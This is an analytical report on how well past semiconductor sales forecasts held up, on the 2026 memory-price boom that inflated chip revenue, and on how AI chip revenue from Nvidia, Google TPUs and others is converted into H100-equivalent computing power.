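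In May, WSTS changed its forecast for 2001 to a decline of 13.5 percent. By then, the research firm Dataquest had cut its forecast four times in a few months, to a decline of 17 percent, according to EE Times' *Worldwide chip sales to fall 17% in 2001, says Dataquest* (2001). Forecasters still expected a recovery in the third quarter, but it never came, as The Register's *World chip sales down 32% during 2001* (2001) noted. In October, WSTS lowered its forecast again, to a decline of 32.1 percent, which nearly matched the actual decline.

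The forecasts for 2017 rose in much the same way. WSTS (2016) first forecast growth of 3.3 percent, and WSTS (2017) raised this to 6.5 percent in February. Digital TV News' *Global semiconductor sales expected to grow 17% in 2017* (2017) reported that the forecast was raised from 11.5 to 17 percent in August. The November forecast was 20.6 percent, and sales grew by 21.7 percent.

WSTS (2018) initially forecast that chip sales would grow by 2.6 percent in 2019. In February, WSTS (2019) revised this to a 3 percent decline, and in August another WSTS update revised it to a 13.3 percent decline. Sales fell by 12.1 percent, slightly less than the August forecast.

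These years suggest that a large revision early in the year is often followed by another in the same direction. If forecasters used all their information efficiently, one revision wouldn't help predict the direction of the next. One reason for the pattern is that the formula WSTS uses between meetings keeps the old growth rates even when the trend has changed.

Newer forecasts are not always more accurate, though. In May 2004, WSTS expected growth of 8.5 percent in 2005. Sales were slowing by the autumn, and WSTS (2004) cut the forecast to 1.2 percent. Sales grew by 6.8 percent in 2005, so the May forecast was closer.

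By late in the year, WSTS knows most of that year's sales. From 2001 to 2017, its autumn estimates for the current year were off by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. The largest error was for 2008. In mid-November, WSTS (2008) still expected sales to grow 2.5 percent that year, and its chairman described "a challenging, yet generally healthy world economy". Sales then fell sharply, and the year's total was 2.7 percent lower than in 2007 and about 5 percent below the estimate.

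### The forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The most accurate public forecast for 2025 came from the research firm IDC, which expected growth of 15 percent, but the market grew by 25.6 percent. According to SEMI, WSTS also forecast 15 percent growth, to $728 billion, after the first half of the year was over. Sales had reached $346 billion by then, so the forecast implied sales of $382 billion in the second half. The full-year total was $795.6 billion, which means second-half sales were about $450 billion, 18 percent more than WSTS had expected.

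Public forecasts of chip sales growth in 2026 ranged from 9.5 to 30 percent. In December 2026, WSTS estimated growth at 126.6 percent. The highest forecast was about 97 percentage points below that estimate.

| Date of WSTS forecast | Sales in 2026 ($ billion) | Sales in 2027 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | about 800 | |
| December 2025 | 975 | |
| June 2026 | 1,511 | 1,914 |
| August 2026 | 1,655 | about 2,100 |
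| December 2026 | 1,803 (estimate) | about 2,600 |

The December 2025 forecast was implausibly low within months. Sales were about $299 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and three more quarters at that level would bring the year's total to almost $1.2 trillion.

The total for 2026 is still an estimate. Sales in the first three quarters were about $1,220 billion. To reach the estimated $1,803 billion, fourth-quarter sales would have to be $583 billion, 13 percent more than in the third. If sales stayed at the third quarter's level, the total would be $1,737 billion, about 4 percent less than estimated. If the estimate were too high by as much as the November 2008 one in percentage terms, the total would be about $90 billion lower.

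If the estimate holds, sales will be 1.85 times what WSTS forecast a year earlier. The forecast for 2001 was too high by a similar factor. It predicted growth of 20.3 percent, which would have brought sales to about $245 billion, roughly 1.77 times the actual figure.

Between June and December, WSTS raised its forecast for 2027 chip sales by more than a third. Somewhat more than half of the increase came from a higher starting point, because WSTS had raised its figure for 2026 by 19 percent. The rest came from faster expected growth in 2027, which WSTS raised from 27 percent to 44 percent.

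Past booms are a reason to be careful with that figure. Between 2000 and 2018, sales grew by more than 20 percent in four separate years. In the years that followed those booms, sales fell by 32 percent the first time, then grew by 6.8, 0.4 and 13.7 percent. Four cases are a small sample, and Nvidia's forecast of 70 percent revenue growth is some evidence that 2027 could be different, but growth after these booms never came close to 44 percent.

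Past errors also give a rough idea of the uncertainty that WSTS leaves out. From 2000 to 2019, actual sales ranged from 43 percent below the previous autumn's forecast, in 2001, to 21 percent above it, in 2010. Errors of the same size would put 2027 sales anywhere from $1.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion. Another error like the one for 2026 would put sales well outside this range.

### Several years ahead

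Sixteen WSTS forecasts made from 1999 to 2016 for chip sales two years later missed by an average of 14 percent of the forecast total. In November 2016, for example, WSTS forecast sales of $354 billion for 2018, and actual sales were $468.8 billion, 32 percent more. Forecasts for one year ahead missed by an average of about 10 percent.

In most years, the sales forecast was one of the more reliable steps in estimating future computing power. An error of 14 percent is small compared with the margin of about 1.5 times on Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales. But in 2001 and 2026, the forecast error was larger than that.

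Forecasts three years ahead have ranged from very accurate to far off. In 2000, SIA forecast sales of $319 billion in 2003, according to DQ Week's *SIA forecasts boom in chip market in 2001*. Lab Online's *Industry Forecasts Tipping Global Chip Market to Hit $300 billion by 2003* (2000) reported that Dataquest also expected more than $300 billion. Actual sales in 2003 were $166 billion, and annual sales didn't pass $319 billion until 2014.

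A year later, with the market near its lowest point, SIA forecast sales of $218 billion for 2004, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004* (2001). Actual sales were $213 billion. SIA had expected growth of 21 percent in both 2003 and 2004, but the market grew by 18 percent in 2003 and 28 percent in 2004, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

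A widely repeated forecast was that annual chip sales would reach $1 trillion by 2030, and TSMC later raised its own forecast for that year to $1.5 trillion. Sales passed $1 trillion in the first nine months of 2026. They will pass $1.5 trillion by the end of the year unless fourth-quarter sales fall to little more than half their third-quarter level. On the WSTS estimate, annual sales will reach both levels four years early.

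These forecasts assumed steady growth. Sales would have to grow 8.4 percent a year to rise from $412 billion in 2019 to $1 trillion in 2030. That was faster than the average for the previous two decades, so the forecasts looked fairly optimistic when they became popular.

TSMC's forecast for 2030 could still be close to correct. Most of the growth in 2026 came from memory, whose prices can fall as well as rise, and a 17 percent drop from the 2026 estimate would bring sales back to $1.5 trillion. A forecast for a distant year can be right even if it misses a boom and a slump before then, but those changes matter more to an AI developer planning to buy chips in 2027.

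### Why forecasters miss the turning points

Memory chips are a large part of why chip sales are hard to forecast. Memory chips of the same type from different makers are largely interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. New factories are expensive and take years to build, so when demand exceeds supply, manufacturers can't quickly make more, and buyers bid up the price. Later the new factories start production, often at about the same time, and prices fall. Manufacturers have already paid for the factories by then, so they keep producing even when prices are low.

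In November 2016, WSTS expected memory sales to grow by 4.4 percent in 2017. A year later, WSTS (2017) put their growth at 60.1 percent. This difference explains more than 60 percent of the $66 billion by which total sales exceeded the forecast. A fall in memory sales caused the next large forecast error. In November 2018, WSTS expected memory sales to fall slightly in 2019, but a year later it estimated that they had fallen by 33 percent. Sales of logic chips fell by only 4.3 percent.

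Changes in customers' stocks of chips make the swings larger. Suppose a phone maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps 200 in stock, enough for two months. If it starts to use 110 a month, it will want 220 in stock, so it orders 130 chips that month, 110 to use and 20 to store. If its needs then fall back to 100, it has 20 chips too many and orders only 80. Its use of chips rises and then falls by about 10 percent, but its orders rise by 30 percent and then fall by 38 percent.

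A chipmaker that sees orders rise by 30 percent can't easily tell how much of the increase is going into storage. The experts at WSTS meetings know their customers' orders well, but those orders can mislead them just before a downturn, when orders are high because customers are stocking up. SIA blamed the 2001 slump partly on stocks customers had built up in 2000. Duplicate orders during a shortage can mislead forecasters in a similar way.

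Forecasters also tend to stay close to recent growth and to one another. *iSuppli Trims 2008 Semiconductor Forecast* (Ferguson, 2007) reports that in late 2007 the research firm iSuppli lowered its forecast of 2008 sales growth from 9.3 to 7.5 percent, partly because of the American mortgage crisis. IDC expected growth of 8.1 percent, as CIOL reported, and WSTS (2007) expected 9.1 percent. Sales fell by 2.7 percent, so iSuppli was right about the danger but lowered its forecast by far too little.

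Gartner (2017) made the same kind of mistake before a boom. It correctly expected rising memory prices and restocking by customers to increase sales in 2017, but forecast growth of only 7.2 percent.

Forecasters read the same sales figures, talk to many of the same companies and know one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They do sometimes disagree, and their forecasts for 2020 ranged from zero growth to 10 percent, according to Electronic Specifier's *Semiconductor market finishes 2019 on a high*. Even a range that wide would have missed the actual result in 2001, 2010, 2017, 2019 and 2021.

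Caution can also be a reasonable choice. In 2000, Dataquest correctly predicted that the chip boom would end in a slump, but it expected a short recession in 2003, and the slump came in 2001. A forecaster who predicts a collapse in the wrong year makes two large errors, one for the predicted year and one for the year the collapse happens. Forecasting moderate growth usually gives a smaller average error, even when the forecaster thinks a boom or a slump is quite likely.

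## Why a doubled chip market does not mean doubled computing power

Even a perfectly accurate sales forecast would not show what buyers get for their money. In December 2026, WSTS estimated that chip sales would more than double that year, but chip output grew far less. Higher memory prices accounted for most of the difference.

### Price, quantity and mix

For a single product, revenue is price times quantity, so the growth of revenue is also a product:

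revenue growth factor = price factor × quantity factor

If the price of a chip doubles and its maker sells 10 percent more units, revenue from the chip grows by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, which is growth of 120 percent.

Adding up different products requires a third factor, for the shift between cheap and expensive ones:

revenue growth factor = price factor × quantity factor × mix factor

Suppose the whole market consists of 30,000 simple controllers at $1 each and one AI chip at $30,000, for total sales of $60,000. The next year, customers buy the same number of controllers and two AI chips at the same prices. Sales rise by 50 percent to $90,000, and the supply of AI computing power doubles. The number of chips grows by only 0.003 percent, so almost all the sales growth comes from the shift in mix toward the more expensive chip. If customers had instead bought the same chips as in the first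 year at prices 50 percent higher, sales would also have reached $90,000, but the supply of computing power would not have grown.

New generations of chips make it hard to separate changes in price from changes in quantity, because a chip can cost more than an older one but less per FLOP/s, as the H100 did compared with the P100.

### The 2026 forecast without memory

The WSTS forecast of 1 December 2026, as reported by Libnanews (2026), splits sales as follows.

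| Category | Sales in 2025 ($ billion) | Sales in 2026 ($ billion) | Growth | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 1,023.3 | 345% | 79% |
| Logic | 299.5 | 464.5 | 55% | 16% |
| Everything else | 266.1 | 315.4 | 19% | 5% |
| Total | 795.6 | 1,803.2 | 127% | 100% |
| Total without memory | 565.6 | 779.9 | 38% | 21% |

Without memory, the market grows by 38 percent. That would still be a strong year, but it is less than a third of the headline growth rate. In August, Gartner forecast growth of only 21.9 percent outside memory.

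Removing memory altogether goes too far, however, because manufacturers also produced more of it. Separating the two effects requires a source that counts quantities.

### How much of the growth was price

*Semiconductor Market Outlook* (Metodiev, 2026) presents a June forecast by TechInsights that revenue from integrated circuits, a group that includes memory, logic and most other complex chips, will grow by 110 percent in 2026. The number sold would grow by only 11 percent, from 385 billion to 428 billion. The average price would therefore rise from $1.97 to $3.72, partly because prices increase and partly because more expensive chips make up a larger share of those sold.

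Memory is better measured in bits, the smallest unit of data, than in chips, because each new chip holds more data. TechInsights expects the number of DRAM chips to grow by just 2 percent while output in bits grows by 19 percent. It expects DRAM sales to grow by 288 percent, so the price per bit would rise by a factor of 3.88 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 3.3. For flash memory, it expects sales to grow by 336 percent and bits by 15 percent, so the price per bit would rise by a factor of 3.8.

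These figures allow a rough adjustment of the WSTS forecast for higher memory prices. If memory output grew by 19 percent and prices stayed at their 2025 level, memory sales in 2026 would be about $274 billion instead of $1,023 billion. The whole market would grow by 32 percent, to about $1,054 billion. Higher memory prices thus account for about three quarters of the growth that WSTS forecast. The calculation combines forecasts made six months apart, but memory makers can't change their output much in that time.

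Part of the increase in the price per bit comes from a change in mix, because AI companies are buying more HBM, which costs more per bit than ordinary DRAM. This part is probably small. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) puts spending on HBM for AI chips at about $32 billion in 2025. Even if that spending tripled in 2026, the extra $64 billion would be only about 15 percent of the increase in DRAM sales that TechInsights expects.

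Shipments of the materials used to make chips provide another check on how much production has grown. Aasholm used the costs reported by materials suppliers to estimate that their shipments at the end of 2025 were about 7 percent above their last peak. From the bottom of the previous downturn to the end of 2025, chip sales grew by 116 percent and materials sales by 3 percent. SEMI (2025) was less optimistic about silicon wafers and didn't expect their total area to set a new annual record until 2028. Wafer area grew faster in 2026, by 13.1 percent in the first quarter and 7.4 percent in the second (SEMI 2026), but still much more slowly than chip sales.

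Chip counts can also mislead, because a one-dollar controller and an AI chip each count as one unit. TechInsights expects sales of 1,161 billion semiconductors of all kinds in 2026. About 0.15 billion of them, or one in 7,700, would be GPUs, but these would bring in 13 percent of the revenue. If GPU production doubled, the total number of chips would rise by about 0.01 percent.

Even the number of GPUs is a poor measure of AI computing power. TechInsights' figures imply an average price of about $1,500, far below the price of an AI chip, so most of these GPUs must be cheaper products such as graphics chips for PCs. Unit counts are good evidence that prices drove the 2026 boom, but they don't measure how much computing power AI companies received.

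### How AI made ordinary memory scarce

HBM is a form of DRAM, and manufacturers can use much of the same factory space for either. HBM needs considerably more wafer area than ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, according to *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices. A factory that switches to HBM therefore loses more bits of ordinary memory than it gains in HBM.

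Suppose HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and a factory makes 100 units of ordinary memory from 100 wafers. If it moves 15 wafers to HBM, it makes 85 units of ordinary memory and 5 of HBM. Total output falls by 10 percent even though the factory processes the same number of wafers.

The industry couldn't easily make up the loss with more wafers. In February 2026, Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* estimated that the number of wafers entering DRAM production was growing by only 6 to 8 percent a year. Memory makers had also cut investment in the previous downturn. Aasholm attributes the shortage partly to a fall in equipment purchases in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based.

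DRAM makers once increased the amount of data stored per unit of chip area about a hundredfold in a decade, but they only doubled it in the last ten years, according to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026). So increasing output now depends mainly on adding factory space.

The shortage soon spread to products unrelated to AI. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) describes how manufacturers moved capacity to HBM and server memory, leaving less for PCs and phones. By February, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90 to 95 percent in one quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). Because DRAM was more profitable than flash, some manufacturers then converted flash production to DRAM, which limited the supply of flash as well.

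Prices rose this much even though TrendForce put the gap between DRAM supply and demand in 2026 at only 1 to 2 percent. Phones and servers don't work without memory, and their makers have no substitute for it, so they will pay several times the usual price before they stop production. The gap would also have been larger if high prices had not put some buyers off. In April, Gartner expected high prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028, Evertiq reported.

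### What expensive memory does to an AI budget

AI companies pay these higher prices too, because their servers contain ordinary DRAM and flash storage as well as HBM. Contract prices for server DRAM rose by about 64 percent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected a further rise of 270 percent in 2026, according to UDN's *TrendForce：記憶體占主要 CSP 資本支出比重將高達68%*. Together these increases would multiply the price by about six (1.64 × 3.7).

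Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Processor dies accounted for only about 13 percent. The cost estimates are uncertain, and if they were all wrong in the worst possible combination, HBM's share in late 2025 could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent.

The effect of HBM prices on the price of a chip depends on the seller's margin. A chip that sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make has a gross margin of 75 percent, the same as Nvidia's. If HBM is 63 percent of the production cost, the chip contains $6,300 worth of it. TrendForce thought HBM contract prices could rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027. If they doubled, the production cost would rise to $16,300.

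If Nvidia adds only the extra cost to its price, the chip sells for $46,300, and a fixed budget buys 14 percent fewer chips. If Nvidia keeps its margin at 75 percent, the price rises to $65,200, and the same budget buys 39 percent fewer. Birmingham reported a price increase of about 15 percent, which is close to the first case. Nvidia also pays much less than the market price for memory, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gives it more room to hold prices down.

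Faster chips counteract higher prices. Somala found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. If a new generation would normally bring that improvement, a 16 percent price increase would reduce it to 29 percent, and a 63 percent increase would turn it into a 9 percent loss. Expensive memory is therefore more likely to slow the growth of computing power per dollar than to reverse it, unless chip sellers fully protect their margins.

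Estimates of memory's share of all data centre spending vary widely. SemiAnalysis expected memory to take about 30 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026, up from about 8 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the share at 47 percent in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The two estimates for 2026 differ by about $130 billion, based on the $770 billion in capital expenditure that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected for that year.

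TrendForce's figure for memory's share of cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2027 looks too high. TrendForce expected total capital expenditure to grow by 50 percent that year. If the total is 100 in 2026, 47 goes to memory and 53 to everything else. In 2027, the total is 150, with 102 going to memory and 48 to everything else. Cloud companies would then spend 9 percent less on processors, networks, buildings and power in a year when WSTS expects sales of logic chips to grow by 49 percent. TrendForce did think cloud companies might raise their budgets further to get the AI chips they wanted, which would reduce memory's share.

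In all these estimates, a growing share of AI spending goes to memory. A forecaster who assumes that doubling capital expenditure will double computing power would therefore overestimate the supply. According to Somala, Microsoft and Meta have attributed about $25 billion and $10 billion of their capital expenditure to higher component prices, and that money buys no additional computing power.

Higher memory prices do not necessarily reduce the number of AI chips the world makes. When production capacity limits output, AI companies with enough money can still buy every chip, and the higher prices mainly transfer money to memory makers. But developers with fixed budgets lose chips to richer ones, and phone and PC makers lose memory to data centres.

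Buyers can also save money by using less memory. TrendForce mentions smaller memory modules in servers and less HBM in future AI chips. Less HBM could reduce a chip's useful computing power without changing its peak FLOP/s, so an estimate in H100-equivalents would not show the loss.

### High prices and new factories

Forecasters who remove price increases from the sales figures lose some useful information. Cloud companies would not pay six times as much for memory unless they expected a lot of demand for AI, although some of their orders could be duplicates. High prices also give manufacturers a reason to build factories and the money to do so. SEMI (2026) expected sales of chipmaking equipment to grow 23.2 percent in 2026 and to reach a record $229 billion in 2028.

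Memory prices started rising sharply in the second half of 2025. TrendForce expected new DRAM factories to begin meaningful production in the second half of 2027 and to add substantial output only in 2028, about two and a half years after the price rise began. TechInsights also forecast the fastest growth for 2028, with DRAM output in bits growing by 19 percent in 2026, 17 percent in 2027 and 26 percent in 2028.

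Existing factories can respond sooner by adopting newer production processes. Samsung's latest DRAM process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than an older one, according to Patel and colleagues. The gain is smaller at first because more chips are defective while engineers improve the process.

A memory boom began in 1993 with the spread of Windows PCs, and manufacturers expanded so much that prices fell by more than 60 percent in the mid-1990s. Patel and colleagues note that previous booms typically turned into downturns within one or two years, but they expect the current one to last longer, partly because DRAM has become much harder to improve.

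Flash memory was already approaching a downturn in November 2026. TrendForce forecast that flash output would grow by 25 to 30 percent in 2027 and that prices would start falling in the first quarter (Kwon, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). One reason was that Chinese cloud companies couldn't get enough GPUs, so they needed less storage. TrendForce expected DRAM to remain scarce, but its prices to rise more slowly and possibly level off in the second half of the year.

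It still expected DRAM sales to grow by 69 percent in 2027. This is consistent with prices that level off, because annual growth compares one year's average with the previous year's. Prices rose throughout 2026, so even if they stopped rising on 1 January, the average for 2027 would be much higher than for 2026.

The same effect explains much of the WSTS forecast for 2027. WSTS's estimate for 2026 implies fourth-quarter sales of about $583 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $2.33 trillion, 29 percent more than sales for all of 2026. About two thirds of the 44 percent growth that WSTS expects would therefore occur even if quarterly sales stayed at that level throughout 2027.

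When memory prices fall, total chip sales can instead understate growth in the supply of computing hardware. TechInsights expects semiconductor sales of $2,278 billion in 2029, almost the same as the $2,273 billion it expects in 2027. Over the same period, it expects DRAM output in bits to grow by 58 percent and GPU sales to grow by 37 percent.

### Which part of a forecast to use for AI

Logic is the most useful category in the WSTS forecast for estimating computing power, because it includes AI processors and excludes memory sold separately. The logic forecast has also changed much less than the total. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast logic sales of $391 billion in 2026. A year later, the 2026 forecast was 19 percent higher for logic and 85 percent higher for the whole market.

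The main weakness of the logic category is that it also includes phone processors, network chips and many other products. Sales of these usually grow more slowly than sales of AI chips, so growth in the whole category understates growth in AI chips. If AI chips made up half of logic sales in 2025 and sales of the other products grew by 10 percent in 2026, total logic growth of 55 percent would mean that AI chip sales had doubled. If AI chips made up only a third, the same total growth would mean that their sales had grown by about 145 percent.

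Gartner's estimate of revenue from AI data centres avoids this problem because it classifies chips by where they are used, but rising memory prices push it up. Memory prices more than tripled in 2026, so the logic category is the safer guide to growth in computing power for that year. Gartner's estimate would be more useful with separate figures for memory and processors.

Memory prices can also affect logic sales, because companies can report an AI chip and its HBM as a single logic product. The $6,300 price increase in the example above would then count as logic revenue, even though the chip is no faster. Some of the 55 percent growth in logic sales in 2026 may therefore come from more expensive memory.

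## Converting AI chip revenue into computing power

The quarterly revenue reported by companies that sell AI chips is a more direct starting point than the broad logic category. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate the computing power of the chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company. For Amazon and Huawei, it relies mainly on chip counts from Amazon and from analysts who follow Huawei. Its database leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, which it thinks together provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

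### From Nvidia's revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it estimates Nvidia's sales:

1. Take Nvidia's data centre revenue and remove networking equipment. More than 80 percent usually remains, which Nvidia reports as "compute" revenue.
2. Remove software and cloud services, which are 1 to 5 percent of compute revenue.
3. Divide the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers told investors about each model's sales.
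4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply the number of chips by the model's peak speed relative to an H100.

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three very different products. One was the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls on China. H20 sales were $4.6 billion, or about 13 percent of compute revenue, so compute revenue was about $35 billion. Blackwell chips, mainly the B200, made up nearly 70 percent. The remaining 17 percent or so came from the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

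| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Estimated price | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 24.5 | $37,000 | 662,000 | 2.53 | 1,670,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 5.9 | $25,600 | 230,000 | 1 | 230,000 |
| H20 | 4.6 | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| Total | 35.0 | | 1,296,000 | | 1,960,000 |

This simplified version skips the second step. Epoch AI publishes its results by calendar quarter, and converting them back to Nvidia's fiscal quarters gives about 630,000 B200s, 5 percent fewer than in the table.

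The amount of computing power behind a given revenue depends heavily on which chips were sold. The H20 brought in 13 percent of the revenue but provided only 3 percent of the computing power. A dollar spent on B200s bought about five times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s, so a forecaster who divided total revenue by one average price would miss most of the effect of a change in the mix of chips.

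Prices are the other main source of error. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of a B200 was between $33,000 and $42,000. $24.5 billion buys 583,000 chips at the higher price and 742,000 at the lower. Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices and revenue shares chosen randomly from the plausible ranges. It reports the median and a range that contains 90 percent of the results. For B200s sold in the first quarter of 2025, the median is 521,000 chips and the range is 444,000 to 609,000.

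### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's own count

The best evidence on prices comes from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each.

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue by chip generation and estimates Hopper sales at about $126 billion. At $25,000 per chip, that would mean 5 million chips, a million more than Huang said. Huang may have rounded his figures, and some of the revenue came from servers and their parts. Epoch AI therefore assumes somewhat higher prices and estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips. It also estimates 2.5 million Blackwell chips, while Huang gave a figure equivalent to 3 million.

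The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains that correcting a programming error raised the estimate above Nvidia's figure, and that Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions. Blackwell is a better test, and Epoch AI's estimate for it was about 15 percent too low. For both generations combined, measured in H100e, the estimate is about 7 percent below the total that Huang's figures imply. This error is small compared with the others involved in estimating training compute from chip sales.

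### Chips without a market price

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which arranges their production and sells them to Google. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The production cost includes the processor die, HBM, advanced packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. Epoch AI estimates this cost at $4,600 to $5,500 for the TPUv7. Broadcom's margin is probably around 60 percent, based on its managers' remarks and analysts' estimates. At that margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's middle estimate of $12,000.

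Broadcom's revenue gives an estimate of how much Google spends on TPUs. In the quarter that ended around the start of August 2026, Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That includes networking chips. If custom AI processors made up 65 percent of it, as they seem to have in 2025, they brought in $10.9 billion. HSBC expected Google to account for 78 percent of this business in 2026, which gives $8.5 billion for TPUs. At $12,000 each, that would buy about 710,000 TPUv7s, equal to 1.65 million H100e.

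Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter was higher, at about 800,000 chips and 2 million H100e. That is an average of 2.5 H100e per chip, more than the TPUv7's 2.3, so the shipments probably included some newer chips. Broadcom started production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, during its third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, and it has been supplying computing hardware for the AI developer Anthropic. Both make it harder to tell how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs.

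A dollar of TPU revenue represents far more computing power than a dollar of Nvidia revenue. At the estimated prices, Google pays about $5,200 per H100e for the TPUv7, while buyers of Nvidia's B300 (an upgraded B200) pay about $17,000. Much of the difference comes from Nvidia's higher margin.

Indirect estimates of chip numbers can be badly wrong, as Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was. Epoch initially relied on satellite images and company statements about two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It thought these held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, but it had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips that was, and it published an estimate of 2.5 million in total. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number.

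This error made little difference to the world total. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the 1.1 million overcounted chips amounted to roughly 0.7 million H100e, or about 4 percent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 vary even more, from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses the higher figure, but even that is only about 4 percent of the computing power sold worldwide that year.

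Estimating computing power requires knowing which chip models were made as well as how many. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPUs Broadcom had been making. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 percent, because it now assumed that more of them were newer models.

### How fast sales of computing power have grown

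Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the explorer's release to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's Nvidia data ended in October 2025, so this total left out most Nvidia sales from the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a more complete total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of it during that year.

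In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing power had grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, it doubles every seven months. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months.

These results are consistent. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies quarterly sales by 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5. That averages 3.3-fold growth per year (the cube root of 37.5), even though sales didn't grow 3.3-fold in any single year. Epoch AI fits its trend to all the quarters instead of averaging whole years, but one exceptional year affects the result in much the same way.

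The year 2023 was exceptional because companies started buying the new H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's January data, quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Sales can grow sixfold from such a low base without using much of the world's chip production. The same growth from 10 million H100e a year would require sales of 60 million the next year.

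Gaps in the data are another reason to use the later starting point. Epoch AI has figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so their earlier sales count as zero. In the January data, these companies accounted for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Adding them made sales appear to jump, so a trend that starts in 2022 is somewhat too steep. Epoch AI thought the effect was minimal, and it later reduced its estimates for Amazon.

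The error from choosing the wrong growth trend compounds each year. After two years, sales of computing power would be 10.9 times their starting level if they grew 3.3-fold per year, but 6.3 times if they grew 2.5-fold. A forecast based on the faster trend would therefore be about 74 percent higher.

The newer trend may also be too high. Epoch AI saw signs that growth had continued to slow since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They might reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

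### From spending forecasts to computing power

Past trends don't use what companies say about next year's sales. A forecaster can include this information with a simple formula:

growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The formula is true by definition, but price-performance growth is hard to know in advance. Epoch AI has used a figure of about 30 percent per year. At that rate, if spending on AI chips grows by 70 percent in a year, the computing power sold grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2.

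In 2025, the largest cloud companies increased their capital expenditure by about 70 percent, so the rule predicted 2.2-fold growth in new computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.7-fold.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of AI chip purchases in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending therefore rose 63 percent, slightly less than the rule assumed, so it does not explain the gap. Growth of 2.7-fold would have required price-performance to improve by about 66 percent (2.7 ÷ 1.63 = 1.66).

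It did improve by about that much. Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, but it measured performance differently. It multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works with, and it counted the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is about one and a half times as fast as the B200 with 4-bit numbers, but no faster with the 8-bit numbers that define the H100e. Using the B300's 8-bit speed instead lowers the improvement to about 67 percent, which accounts for the whole gap.

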